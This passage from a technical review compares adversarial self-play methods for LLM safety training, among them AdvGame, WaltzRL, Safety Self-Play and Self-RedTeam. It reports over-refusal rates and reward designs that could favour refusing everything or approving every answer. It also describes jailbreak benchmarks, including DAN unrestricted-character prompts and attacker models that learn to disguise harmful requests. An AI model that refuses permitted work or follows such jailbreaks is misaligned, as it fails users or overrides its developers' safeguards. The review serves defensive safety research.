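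| Model | Training | Attack success | Benign compliance | XSTest benign compliance | MMLU | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 69.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 71.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama | None | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
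| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 64.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 69.1 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 41.0 |

AdvGame has the lowest attack success rate on both models. The gain also holds against attacks that another language model refines for each target. One such attack succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against an algorithm that searches for harmful strings of text, which succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues expected this limit because they designed the training for attacks in natural language.

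The Llama defender became safer but over-refused. It failed to comply with 30% of the disguised harmless prompts, up from about 1%, although its compliance on XSTest's plain questions rose. Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to a weaker attacker that seldom produced convincing harmless disguises for the defender to train on. Self-RedTeam's similar drop on Llama is consistent with this explanation, but some trait of Llama itself could explain it equally well.

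AdvGame improved both of Llama's chat-quality scores. Qwen's Arena-Hard score rose by 5.8 points, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 2.3, so it is unclear whether its chat quality improved. Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

Self-play may not have caused all of the Self-RedTeam baseline's steep losses on Llama. The baseline's scores on MMLU (64.8) and BIG-Bench Hard (60.9) are close to those of the untrained abliterated Llama (65.5 and 59.8) and well below those of the ordinary Llama (69.3 and 71.7). If the run started from the abliterated copy, much of the loss on these two benchmarks came before self-play. That starting point would not explain the chat results, because the abliterated copy scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the baseline's 13.1.

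#### Which parts of AdvGame matter most

During training, each player generates its prompts or answers from a running average of its weights, and this average becomes the finished model. When Qwen used its latest weights instead, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5%. It was 16.6% with the running average and an attacker that learned only the required format. The learning attacker therefore contributed less to safety than either the averaging or the side-by-side judging. Freezing the attacker also left IFBench and Arena-Hard scores within a point of the full method's.

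The published formula gives the old average a weight of $1-\gamma$, which is only 5% at the stated $\gamma$ of 0.95. A "decay rate" of 0.95 normally means keeping 95% of the old average, so anyone repeating the work should check how the code computes the average.

Paulus and colleagues also ran a version with direct numerical rewards and the GRPO algorithm. On Llama, it reduced WildJailbreak attack success to 1.5%, but compliance with disguised harmless prompts fell to 45.6%, and chat scores fell to 18.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 20.7 on Arena-Hard. Separate weights and a non-zero-sum game were evidently not enough to protect chat quality. This version changed both the type of reward and the algorithm, and Paulus and colleagues say better tuning might improve it.

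AdvGame takes a lot of compute. Each run could use 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, while Self-RedTeam's Llama run without auxiliary SFT took about 11 GPU-hours.

### A second model that repairs answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, remove the learning attacker. Their method, WaltzRL, trains two models to cooperate on a fixed set of difficult prompts. A conversation agent writes an answer. A feedback agent then decides whether the answer is unsafe or an over-refusal and, if so, writes advice for a second attempt. Developers deploy both models together, so an attack has to get past both.

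In one example, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation agent refuses. The feedback agent labels this an over-refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms. The revised answer does so and recommends professional tax advice.

The conversation agent earns a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A bare refusal and safe guidance therefore earn the same reward when the prompt is harmful. The classifier WildGuard labels the answers, but each prompt is labelled harmful or harmless according to the dataset it came from, so a judge can't mistake a suspicious but harmless prompt for a harmful one.

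The feedback agent's reward is

$$R_f = 0.65\,R_{\mathrm{DIR}}R_{\mathrm{label}} + 0.25\,R_{\mathrm{label}} + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{format}}.$$

$R_{\mathrm{DIR}}$, the dynamic improvement reward, is the conversation agent's reward after the advice minus its reward before. $R_{\mathrm{label}}$ is 1 if the feedback agent judged the first answer correctly, and $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if its output has the required format. A feedback agent that correctly spots an over-refusal and gives advice that fixes it earns the full 1.0.

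Only the feedback agent learns in the first stage of training, and both models learn in the second. Zhang and colleagues drop the middle term in the second stage because most answers are good by then, and keeping it might teach the feedback agent to approve everything.

Dropping this term means that, in the second stage, the feedback agent earns 0.1 whether it leaves a good answer alone or makes it worse. If it objects to a good first answer and its advice makes the answer worse, the improvement is −1, but $R_{\mathrm{label}}$ is 0 because the agent misjudged the first answer, and this cancels the penalty. This could help explain why the agent stepped in on 43.1% of OR-Bench prompts after the second stage, up from 29.9% after the first.

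Zhang and colleagues started both agents from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained them on 10,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench. The baselines include ordinary reinforcement learning of the conversation agent alone and Llama Guard 4, a filter that replaces unsafe answers with refusals. None of the training prompts came from FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety.

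| System | WildJailbreak attack success | FORTRESS attack success | OR-Bench over-refusal | FORTRESS over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Untrained model with filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with filter | 7.3% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
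| Untrained pair of agents | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Training the conversation agent alone produced most of the reduction in over-refusal. Adding the feedback agent mainly improved safety, and it increased refusals much less than the filter did. Almost all of the fall in over-refusal was on OR-Bench, which supplied half of the training prompts. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that adapt to the system would be a harder test.

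Detailed feedback matters most for undoing refusals, because a model that has refused once seems to need a reason to change its answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the feedback with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, average attack success across three benchmarks fell from 26.5% to 7.0%, but average over-refusal fell only from 25.7% to 16.6%.

Even so, a revised answer isn't always useful. In another published example, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. After feedback, the model replaces its refusal with a balanced overview of conservation and economic growth that barely addresses the question. Under WaltzRL's reward, this would count as a complete success.

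General capability changed little, although the training included no ordinary chat prompts. MMLU went from 68.0% to 68.1% and GPQA from 34.8% to 33.8%. On AlpacaEval 2, the conversation agent's length-controlled win rate was 37.2% before training. After training, it was 35.9% without the feedback agent and 35.3% with it. The trained feedback agent gave advice on 6.7% of these prompts, down from 42.6% before training, when its advice had lowered the win rate by five points.

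### Replaying failures under a reward for refusing

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safety Self-Play, which keeps one model in both roles and returns to a zero-sum reward. A judge rates each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (a fully harmful answer). The defender receives $(5 - \text{score})/4$ and the attacker $(\text{score} - 1)/4$, so the two rewards always add up to 1. All 5,000 training goals are harmful, so a defender that refused everything would receive the maximum reward.

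The new element is a memory of failures. When the defender's reward falls below 0.5, training stores the attack prompt, and when the attacker's does, training stores its goal. Later steps replay the stored cases with the highest priority under an upper-confidence-bound rule:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = (1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the latest reward on case $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times training has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored cases and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. The first term favours severe failures and the second favours cases that training has rarely replayed. A case leaves the store once its reward reaches 0.5.

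Each store settled at about 80 cases. With $N = 80$, the second term is 2.96 for a case that training has never replayed. A complete failure (reward 0) that training has replayed once scores $1 + 2.96/\sqrt{2} = 3.09$. A milder failure (reward 0.25) that it has never replayed scores $0.75 + 2.96 = 3.71$, so training replays it first.

At first, the rule therefore replays stored cases almost in turn. If the judge gives whole-number scores, every stored case has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so severity can change the priority by only 0.25. After a few rounds, that difference begins to outweigh one extra replay. For example, a complete failure replayed three times has a priority of 2.48, just above the 2.46 of a milder failure replayed twice.

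An answer with a score of 3 earns exactly 0.5, so it never enters the store. But Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as a successful attack in their evaluation, so training never revisits some of the failures they measure.

Safety Self-Play training cut the success rates of six types of attack on Qwen2.5 7B from between 38.6% and 94.5% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. With ACE-Safety, another method in which attacks and defences evolve together, the rates were between 2.5% and 5.2%. Choosing stored cases for replay at random, instead of by the priority rule, raised the rates for Safety Self-Play to between 3.5% and 4.8%, and removing replay raised them to between 4.3% and 5.8%. On Mistral, however, random choice did slightly better than the priority rule against three of the six attacks.

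Using separate models for the attacker and defender made the Qwen defender worse, with attack success rates of 4.9% to 7.1%. Supporters of separate weights would predict an improvement.

On OR-Bench, the trained Qwen, Llama and Mistral models refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts, fewer than with any of the four other defences compared. But the table has no figure for the untrained models, so it can't show whether training increased over-refusal.

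Wang and colleagues tested the three models' general capability on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and all 18 scores were lower after training. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 79.5 to 72.6, and Llama's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 84.5 to 75.3. Wang and colleagues still describe the models' core capabilities as largely preserved, mainly because the other defences often reduced scores more.

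### What each paper counts as preserved capability

The four papers make similar claims about general capability on the basis of quite different tests.

| Method | Knowledge and reasoning | Instruction following | Chat quality | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge, BIG-Bench Hard | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | WildJailbreak, XSTest |
| WaltzRL | MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | OR-Bench, FORTRESS |
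| TriPlay-RL | GPQA, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safety Self-Play | MMLU, GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP | Not tested | Not tested | OR-Bench, without an untrained baseline |

Wang and colleagues describe MMLU and GPQA as tests of "helpfulness", but both are multiple-choice knowledge tests. Tan and colleagues reward useful guidance directly, but they have no chat benchmark to show whether users would notice an improvement. The evidence on chat quality therefore comes only from AdvGame and WaltzRL, and WaltzRL has no attacker that learns.

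Only Wang and colleagues report averages over three independent runs. Tan and colleagues average 32 sampled attempts per benchmark, which reduces the noise in testing one trained model but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The tables for AdvGame and WaltzRL give one figure per model, with no range across training runs.

Paulus and colleagues treat a fall of more than three points as significant. By that standard, AdvGame weakened Qwen's reasoning somewhat, since Qwen's BIG-Bench Hard score fell by 3.6 points. Whether three points is the right threshold depends on how much scores vary between identical training runs, and measuring that takes more than one run.

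## What happens to general capability, and what protects it

Liu and colleagues ran Self-RedTeam with and without hidden reasoning, with and without auxiliary SFT, and with no attacker. Comparing these runs helps separate the effect of the attack game from the effects of hidden reasoning and SFT. Knowledge scores barely changed in any run. Chat quality and instruction following often fell steeply, mostly in runs that used hidden reasoning without auxiliary SFT.

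### Knowledge scores hold while instruction following falls

In the ICML version, self-play lowered Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score from 63.4% to 44.1%, so the model failed about 100 more of the benchmark's roughly 500 prompts. Its MMLU score went from 65.5% to 65.3%.

The preprint's main experiments, on the abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B, show the same split on more benchmarks. The IFEval column gives the loose prompt-level score, and answer length is the average number of characters per AlpacaEval 2 answer.

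| Training | Answer length | IFEval | MMLU | GPQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,333 | 73.8% | 62.4% | 28.8% | 59.9% |
| Defender-only | 607 | 44.3% | 62.2% | 29.4% | 60.2% |
| Self-play, hidden reasoning | 582 | 40.9% | 62.4% | 29.7% | 60.3% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 2,069 | 47.9% | 62.2% | 29.5% | 59.9% |
| Self-play, hidden reasoning and auxiliary SFT | 1,926 | 59.2% | 62.3% | 29.2% | 59.6% |

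The steady GPQA scores are weak evidence that training preserved capability, because the model's score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options and had little room to fall. BIG-Bench Hard, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is more informative. No training method lowered that score by more than 0.3 points, so the trained models could evidently still work through difficult problems when a test required it.

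La Malfa and colleagues got a less reassuring result for the same method: their 3-billion-parameter model lost almost 20 points on common-sense questions. Differences in how the two groups scored answers may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing program that usually scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. The model doesn't write an answer in this kind of test, so a change in how it writes can't lower the score. A test that looks for the chosen option in a written reply can mark a correct answer wrong because it is badly formatted.

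As in the AdvGame comparison, Llama had lost some knowledge through abliteration before self-play began. The abliterated copy's MMLU score started 5.6 points below the ordinary model's, and self-play didn't restore it.

### Most of the chat loss comes with the reasoning format

In the ICML version, Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 36.91% before training to 20.99% after self-play with hidden reasoning. The win rate after self-play was 37.73% without hidden reasoning, and 38.09% with hidden reasoning and auxiliary SFT.

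The preprint has the same comparison for five models and adds defender-only training. All figures are length-controlled win rates in percent, and only the last column includes auxiliary SFT.

| Model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play, hidden reasoning | Self-play, no hidden reasoning | Self-play, hidden reasoning and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.10 | 13.98 | 14.45 | 18.84 | 20.12 |
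| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.03 | 21.47 | 14.93 | 32.73 | 35.80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.91 | 26.39 | 21.41 | 36.02 | 36.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.74 | 18.48 | 16.86 | 23.67 | 20.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 19.22 | 9.96 | 10.51 | 13.73 | 16.34 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The ordinary Llama model, before any training, scored 24.74% here and 25.14% in another of the preprint's tables. The 14-billion-parameter model with auxiliary SFT scored just below its starting score in the preprint (36.58%) and just above it in the ICML version (38.09%), so the safest reading is that its chat score didn't change.

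The losses with hidden reasoning were much larger, from 6.7 to 20.1 points. Without hidden reasoning, the four ordinary chat models lost between 0.9 and 2.3 points, although they played the same game against an attacker that was also learning.

Defender-only training also reduced general capability. In these runs, the model never writes an attack, but it still reasons before it answers. The two larger Qwen models lost about two-thirds as much capability as they did under self-play, while Qwen2.5 3B and the abliterated Llama lost slightly more than they did under self-play. The damage therefore does not require a learning attacker, though one may add to it. The ordinary Llama model is an exception in the ICML version, where defender-only training reduced its capability far less than self-play did.

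After self-play with hidden reasoning, the abliterated Llama's answers were a quarter of their original length, which may explain what went wrong. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for length, but it can't make up for missing content. A three-sentence reply to a request for a week's travel plan will probably lose even with that adjustment.

Training could favour short answers because the game reward does not increase with detail, while the KL penalty grows with length. In the preprint, the reasoning and answer also shared a 2,048-token limit, so a model that reached the limit before closing the answer section would lose the format reward.

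The instructions are a more likely cause of the short answers. They describe an assistant that thinks about a question and then provides "the answer", which suits an exam question better than a request for advice. If a model responds to them with brief answers, nothing in the game rewards longer ones. The KL penalty can't be the main reason, because the run without hidden reasoning had the same kind of penalty and its answers stayed long. (Their average length, 2,069, exactly matches the figure for the ordinary Llama model in the same table, so it may be a copying error.)

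The abliterated Llama only partly fits this account. Its answers stayed long without hidden reasoning, but it still lost 5.5 points of win rate and 26 points on IFEval, so something besides the reasoning format must have damaged its instruction following.

### Which prompt template the benchmarks used

A model trained with hidden reasoning can receive a question through either of two templates. The default chat template passes on the user's message, while the reasoning template also adds the instructions from training. A mismatch between the two templates could make the model appear to have lost capability.

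Liu and colleagues say they used the default template for the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Their safety tests evidently used the reasoning template, since they allowed 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together and separated out the answer before a classifier judged it. For AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, the two benchmarks with the large losses, they give the sampling settings but don't name the template.

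The untrained model had never learned the reasoning format, so its scores probably came from the default template, although the evaluation may have used the reasoning template for both models. If only the trained model was scored with the reasoning template, the published drop combines the effects of changing the instructions and changing the weights. The untrained model might write short answers under the reasoning instructions, and the trained model might chat much better without them.

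If the evaluations used the default template instead, the loss is more serious, because the model now gives brief answers even outside the format in which it learned to. The model might also include its reasoning in the reply. This would hurt IFEval in particular, since a program that checks whether the whole reply is inside quotation marks will fail one that opens with reasoning. This is less likely on AlpacaEval 2, where the replies were short, because the reasoning would have made them longer.

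Testing both models in both templates would separate the effects. Suppose the untrained model scored 37% in the default template and 25% in the reasoning template, and the trained model scored 36% and 21%. Training would then have lowered the score by 1 point in the default template and 4 in the reasoning template. Comparing the untrained model's 37% with the trained model's 21% would wrongly attribute a 16-point drop to training, when the reasoning template's instructions alone account for 12 of those points. Anyone with enough computing power could run this check, since the original authors' weights are in an official public collection, as xudongwu notes alongside the outside reproduction.

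The template also matters to a developer who plans to release the model. If the safety scores come from the reasoning template and the good chat scores from the default one, users will never get both at once. The scores describe the released assistant only if both were measured with the template it will run in.

### How auxiliary SFT works

Auxiliary SFT gives the model ordinary conversation to practise while it learns the game. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues collected 30,000 prompts, half of them plain harmless requests from WildJailbreak and half single-turn prompts from HelpSteer3, a general chat dataset. They turned these prompts into self-distilled data, meaning training examples whose answers the starting model writes itself:

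1. The starting model answers the prompt in its default chat template.
2. In a new session, the same model reads the prompt and its answer, then writes the reasoning that might have led to that answer.
3. Classifiers remove examples with harmful content or mistaken refusals, which made up less than 3% of the total.
4. The prompt, the reasoning and the answer together form one training example.

The model writes the answer before the reasoning, but the training example puts the reasoning first. So the model learns to reason in the required format and then give the kind of answer it would have given without the reasoning. This could directly counter the tendency towards short replies, and the abliterated Llama's average answer length recovered from 582 to 1,926 characters.

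The loss is the ordinary one for supervised training:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example's reasoning and answer, $D_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the set of examples and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. Unlike SPIN's loss, this one falls only if the examples' reasoning and answers become more probable on average.

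The game and the chat examples change the weights together. In each update, the training program computes the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss on game turns and the gradient of the SFT loss on chat examples, adds them and takes one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{SFT}}\right).$$

This omits optimizer details. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the weight of the SFT loss. Because every step includes both gradients, the chat examples can counter a harmful habit as it forms rather than after self-play ends.

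Self-distilled answers also make the SFT loss behave much like a second KL penalty. If the examples were unfiltered samples from the starting model $\pi_0$ in the same template, the loss for a prompt would average

$$H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy $H(\pi_0)$, measures how varied the starting model's answers are. It doesn't depend on the trained weights, so training can reduce only the second term, the distance between the starting model and the trained one.

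For example, suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer to a question 80% of the time and a brief one 20% of the time. If the trained model does the same, the average loss is 0.50. If the game has reversed the proportions, the loss rises to 1.33, and the difference of 0.83 is the KL divergence. The SFT gradient then makes detailed answers more probable again. An outside dataset with a different style would keep pulling the model towards that style even if the game had done no harm.

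Auxiliary SFT protected chat quality better than instruction following. On the abliterated Llama, it raised the IFEval score from 40.9% to 59.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss. On Qwen2.5-14B, the win rate fully recovered, but the IFEval score still ended six points down. General chat prompts probably contain few of the exact, checkable instructions that IFEval tests, so adding prompts with such instructions to the SFT data would be a reasonable next experiment.

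### What it costs in safety

In the ICML version, adding auxiliary SFT to self-play raised the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. The model was still far safer than before training.

Some loss of safety from the chat examples is unsurprising. They pull the model towards its starting behaviour, and the starting model answered most disguised harmful requests. They are also all helpful answers to harmless prompts, so every SFT gradient pushes the model towards answering.

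The table below shows the preprint's results for all five models. Each cell gives the attack success rate on disguised harmful prompts, then the compliance rate on disguised harmless ones.

| Model | Before training | Self-play, hidden reasoning | Self-play, no hidden reasoning | Self-play, hidden reasoning and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% / 99.2% | 50.9% / 94.4% | 35.5% / 92.0% | 55.4% / 96.0% |
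| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% / 99.2% | 33.4% / 95.2% | 37.9% / 95.6% | 48.4% / 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% / 99.2% | 24.7% / 95.2% | 34.1% / 96.0% | 41.9% / 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% / 98.4% | 14.4% / 83.2% | 0.9% / 45.2% | 19.2% / 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% / 99.2% | 53.6% / 91.8% | 6.2% / 47.0% | 24.0% / 80.6% |

On the four ordinary chat models, auxiliary SFT raised attack success by 4.5 to 17.2 points and compliance with harmless prompts by 1.6 to 7.6 points. So it reduced over-refusal as well as protecting chat quality.

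On the abliterated Llama, both effects were reversed. Attack success fell by 29.6 points and compliance by 11.2, although the chat examples contained no harmful requests to refuse. Practising coherent reasoning may have helped this model recognize disguised requests during the game, but the experiments don't test that.

For the Qwen models, leaving out hidden reasoning looks like a better trade-off than keeping it and adding SFT. Attack success was 7.8 to 19.9 points lower, but compliance with harmless prompts was also 2 to 4 points lower and win rate 0.6 to 3.1 points lower. *MAGIC* also left out hidden reasoning, and its 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender kept its chat score without auxiliary SFT.

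The same choice would work poorly for Llama. Without hidden reasoning, the ordinary Llama model complied with only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts in the ICML version, not much better than in the preprint. Yet its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by just 1.1 points in the preprint. The benchmark's everyday requests seldom look dangerous, so a model can refuse half the harmless prompts that look suspicious and still score well.

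Llama also benefits less from auxiliary SFT. In the ICML version, the ordinary model still lost 13.5% of its original win rate even with SFT. Liu and colleagues observe in the preprint that self-play consistently affects Llama models' chat scores more than Qwen models', so a recipe that preserves chat quality in one family may not do so in the other. The preprint's six training variants don't include SFT combined with self-play without hidden reasoning. Testing that combination would be a natural next step, since SFT reduced Llama's over-refusal and leaving out the reasoning protected its chat score.

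### What the KL penalty can and cannot protect

Self-RedTeam's KL penalty compares the model with its starting checkpoint only on text generated during the game, so it does little to protect the quality of ordinary conversation. If the trained model starts giving worse travel advice, the penalty doesn't change, because no prompt in the game asks for travel advice.

The penalty also applies within the template used for training. In a run with hidden reasoning, the reference is the starting model's behaviour under the reasoning instructions. If that model gives terse answers under those instructions, the penalty helps keep them terse. Auxiliary SFT has a better reference for chat because the starting model writes its example answers in the default template.

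The penalty within the game is weak. If the opponent stayed fixed and the algorithm reached its exact optimum, the defender's answers would follow the same kind of formula as in AdvGame, but with $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1. A reward advantage of 2 would then multiply one answer's probability relative to another's by $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. The low learning rate, the clipping and the small number of steps must be keeping the model far from that optimum.

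A much stronger penalty would preserve old behaviour, including the behaviour that safety training is meant to change. Suppose a model initially refuses a harmful prompt 1% of the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer, and the reward is 2 for refusing and −2 for the harmful answer. The optimal policy would refuse only 36% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but practically always with $\beta = 0.01$.

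Liu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.01 in every run, so their ablations can't show how much the KL penalty contributed. *MAGIC* used no KL penalty, and its 14-billion-parameter defender's MMLU score held steady. The penalty is therefore probably not essential for preserving knowledge, although *MAGIC* differs from Self-RedTeam in many other ways.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of old skills as it learns a new task. Two recent papers find that reinforcement learning causes less of it than SFT, and both attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself writes during training.

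*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets under both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. To investigate why reinforcement learning causes less divergence, it compares four training methods on science questions. GRPO and a simple form of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 train on the model's current answers. SFT and SimPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, use data fixed in advance. GRPO and SimPO learn from bad answers as well as good ones, while REINFORCE and SFT learn only from good ones.

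Both on-policy methods matched the others' accuracy with much less divergence from the original model. Learning from bad answers was not the critical factor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. On-policy training rewards every correct answer, so the model can reach perfect accuracy while keeping the two methods in the same proportion, with A at 75% and B at 25%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then 0.92. Fine-tuning on an SFT dataset that contains only method B solutions would take the model to 100% B. Accuracy would be the same, but the divergence would be 2.30, because the model would no longer use method A, which it originally used most often.

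*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of moving a model towards a target distribution in a simplified setting. SFT corresponds to forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to anything in the target. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, which penalizes a model for putting probability where the target has little. With forward KL, a gain of 0.9 on the new task came with a 0.12 reduction in the model's overlap with its old distribution. Reverse KL moved the part of the model that handled the new task and left the old part largely intact.

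The paper then tests practical training runs and concludes that the resistance to forgetting comes from on-policy data, not from KL regularization or the method of estimating advantages. This is further reason to doubt that Self-RedTeam's small KL penalty preserved the model's knowledge. The attack game is itself on-policy, since the defender trains on answers it has just written, so these papers would predict the steady MMLU scores.

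On-policy training doesn't guarantee that result. Safety Self-Play also trains a model on its own current answers, yet Qwen's MMLU score fell by seven points. Safety Self-Play's reward favours refusal, and its training goals are all harmful. The model may therefore have had to move further from its starting behaviour, or it may have learned to avoid answering some test questions.

The size of the required change might also explain the abliterated Llama's unusual losses. Self-play without hidden reasoning raised that model's rate of safe responses to OR-Bench's toxic requests from 1.4% to 84.4%. The ordinary Llama's rate rose only from 86.4% to 95.3%, and it lost far less of its win rate. *RL's Razor* would predict more forgetting in the abliterated model, provided its KL divergence was also larger. The two sets of runs come from different stages of the project, so other settings may have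 differed too.

*Retaining by Doing* also reports that fine-tuning on data from the initial model alone is not enough to prevent forgetting, whereas data regenerated at every epoch, or taken from a reinforcement learning run, can substantially reduce it. Auxiliary SFT in Self-RedTeam does use data from the initial model alone, but its purpose is to preserve ordinary chat ability while the model learns the new behaviour through the game, so the starting model's answers are the right target. The finding is more relevant to a developer who wants to replace the game with SFT on a fixed set of safe answers.

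Neither paper's explanation covers the loss of chat quality very well. On-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model, but a model can stay close to the original and still give less useful answers. If a curt reply wins the game and is already fairly probable in the training template, the nearest winning model may give curt replies. The model may still be able to write good answers but no longer do so by default.

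The success of auxiliary SFT doesn't settle this, because the chat examples were part of training from the beginning and may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it. A short round of SFT after self-play ends would be a better test. If training on a few hundred of the model's original answers restored its chat quality, the skill had probably survived self-play.

### Capabilities the experiments did not cover

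Every game in Self-RedTeam ends after one prompt and one answer, and the HelpSteer3 prompts used for auxiliary SFT are also single-turn. Nothing in the training specifically protects a model's ability to remember an earlier request or correct itself over a long conversation. The preprint does test three-turn conversations, but only for safety. Attack success on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 76% to 66%, which doesn't show whether the model became worse at helping someone over several turns.

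Liu and colleagues didn't test coding or tool use either. Among other safety games, TriPlay-RL left scores on a coding benchmark nearly unchanged, while Safety Self-Play lowered scores on both coding benchmarks it used. Tool use may be at greater risk because a model has to format its requests to other programs exactly. The large IFEval losses are a reason to test tool use before giving a self-play-trained model any tools.

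The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and the results don't show a trend with size that would carry over to larger models. In the preprint, the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models lost 32%, 57% and 42% of their original win rates after self-play with hidden reasoning. With auxiliary SFT, all three ended within 5% of their original win rates, with no steady improvement or decline as size increased.

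## Comparison with defender-only training and supervised fine-tuning

A developer can train a chat model for safety without training an attacker. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts is simpler than self-play, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written refusals is simpler still. Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a fairly direct comparison between self-play and reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, but the evidence on SFT comes from separate experiments on different models.

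### Five models trained with and without an attacker

Liu and colleagues trained each of their five models twice, once with defender-only training and once with self-play, adding auxiliary SFT both times. In each cell below, the first percentage is for defender-only training and the second is for self-play. The last column shows on how many of the nine harm benchmarks self-play did better.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Compliance, disguised harmless prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Self-play ahead on harm |
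|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 98.5 / 96.6 | 22.0 / 21.2 | 8 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 97.9 | 35.6 / 34.9 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 96.9 | 35.5 / 38.1 | 7 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 94.1 / 93.6 | 22.6 / 21.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 43.2 / 24.0 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 89.4 / 80.6 | 14.6 / 16.3 | 7 of 9 |

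Self-play had a lower attack success rate than defender-only training for all five models, both on WildJailbreak and on the disguised prompts of WildGuardTest, another set of harmful requests. On DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions, self-play did better only for the abliterated Llama, and the other four differences were under one point. For the ordinary Llama, defender-only training did better on six of the nine harm benchmarks and tied on one.

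Self-play also made every model less willing to answer disguised harmless prompts, by 0.5 to 8.8 points. Self-play had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate on two models and a lower one on three. On the four ordinary chat models, the two methods differed by at most 1.5 points on IFEval and 0.1 points on MMLU. Training the attacker too seems to do little extra damage to general capability when both runs include auxiliary SFT.

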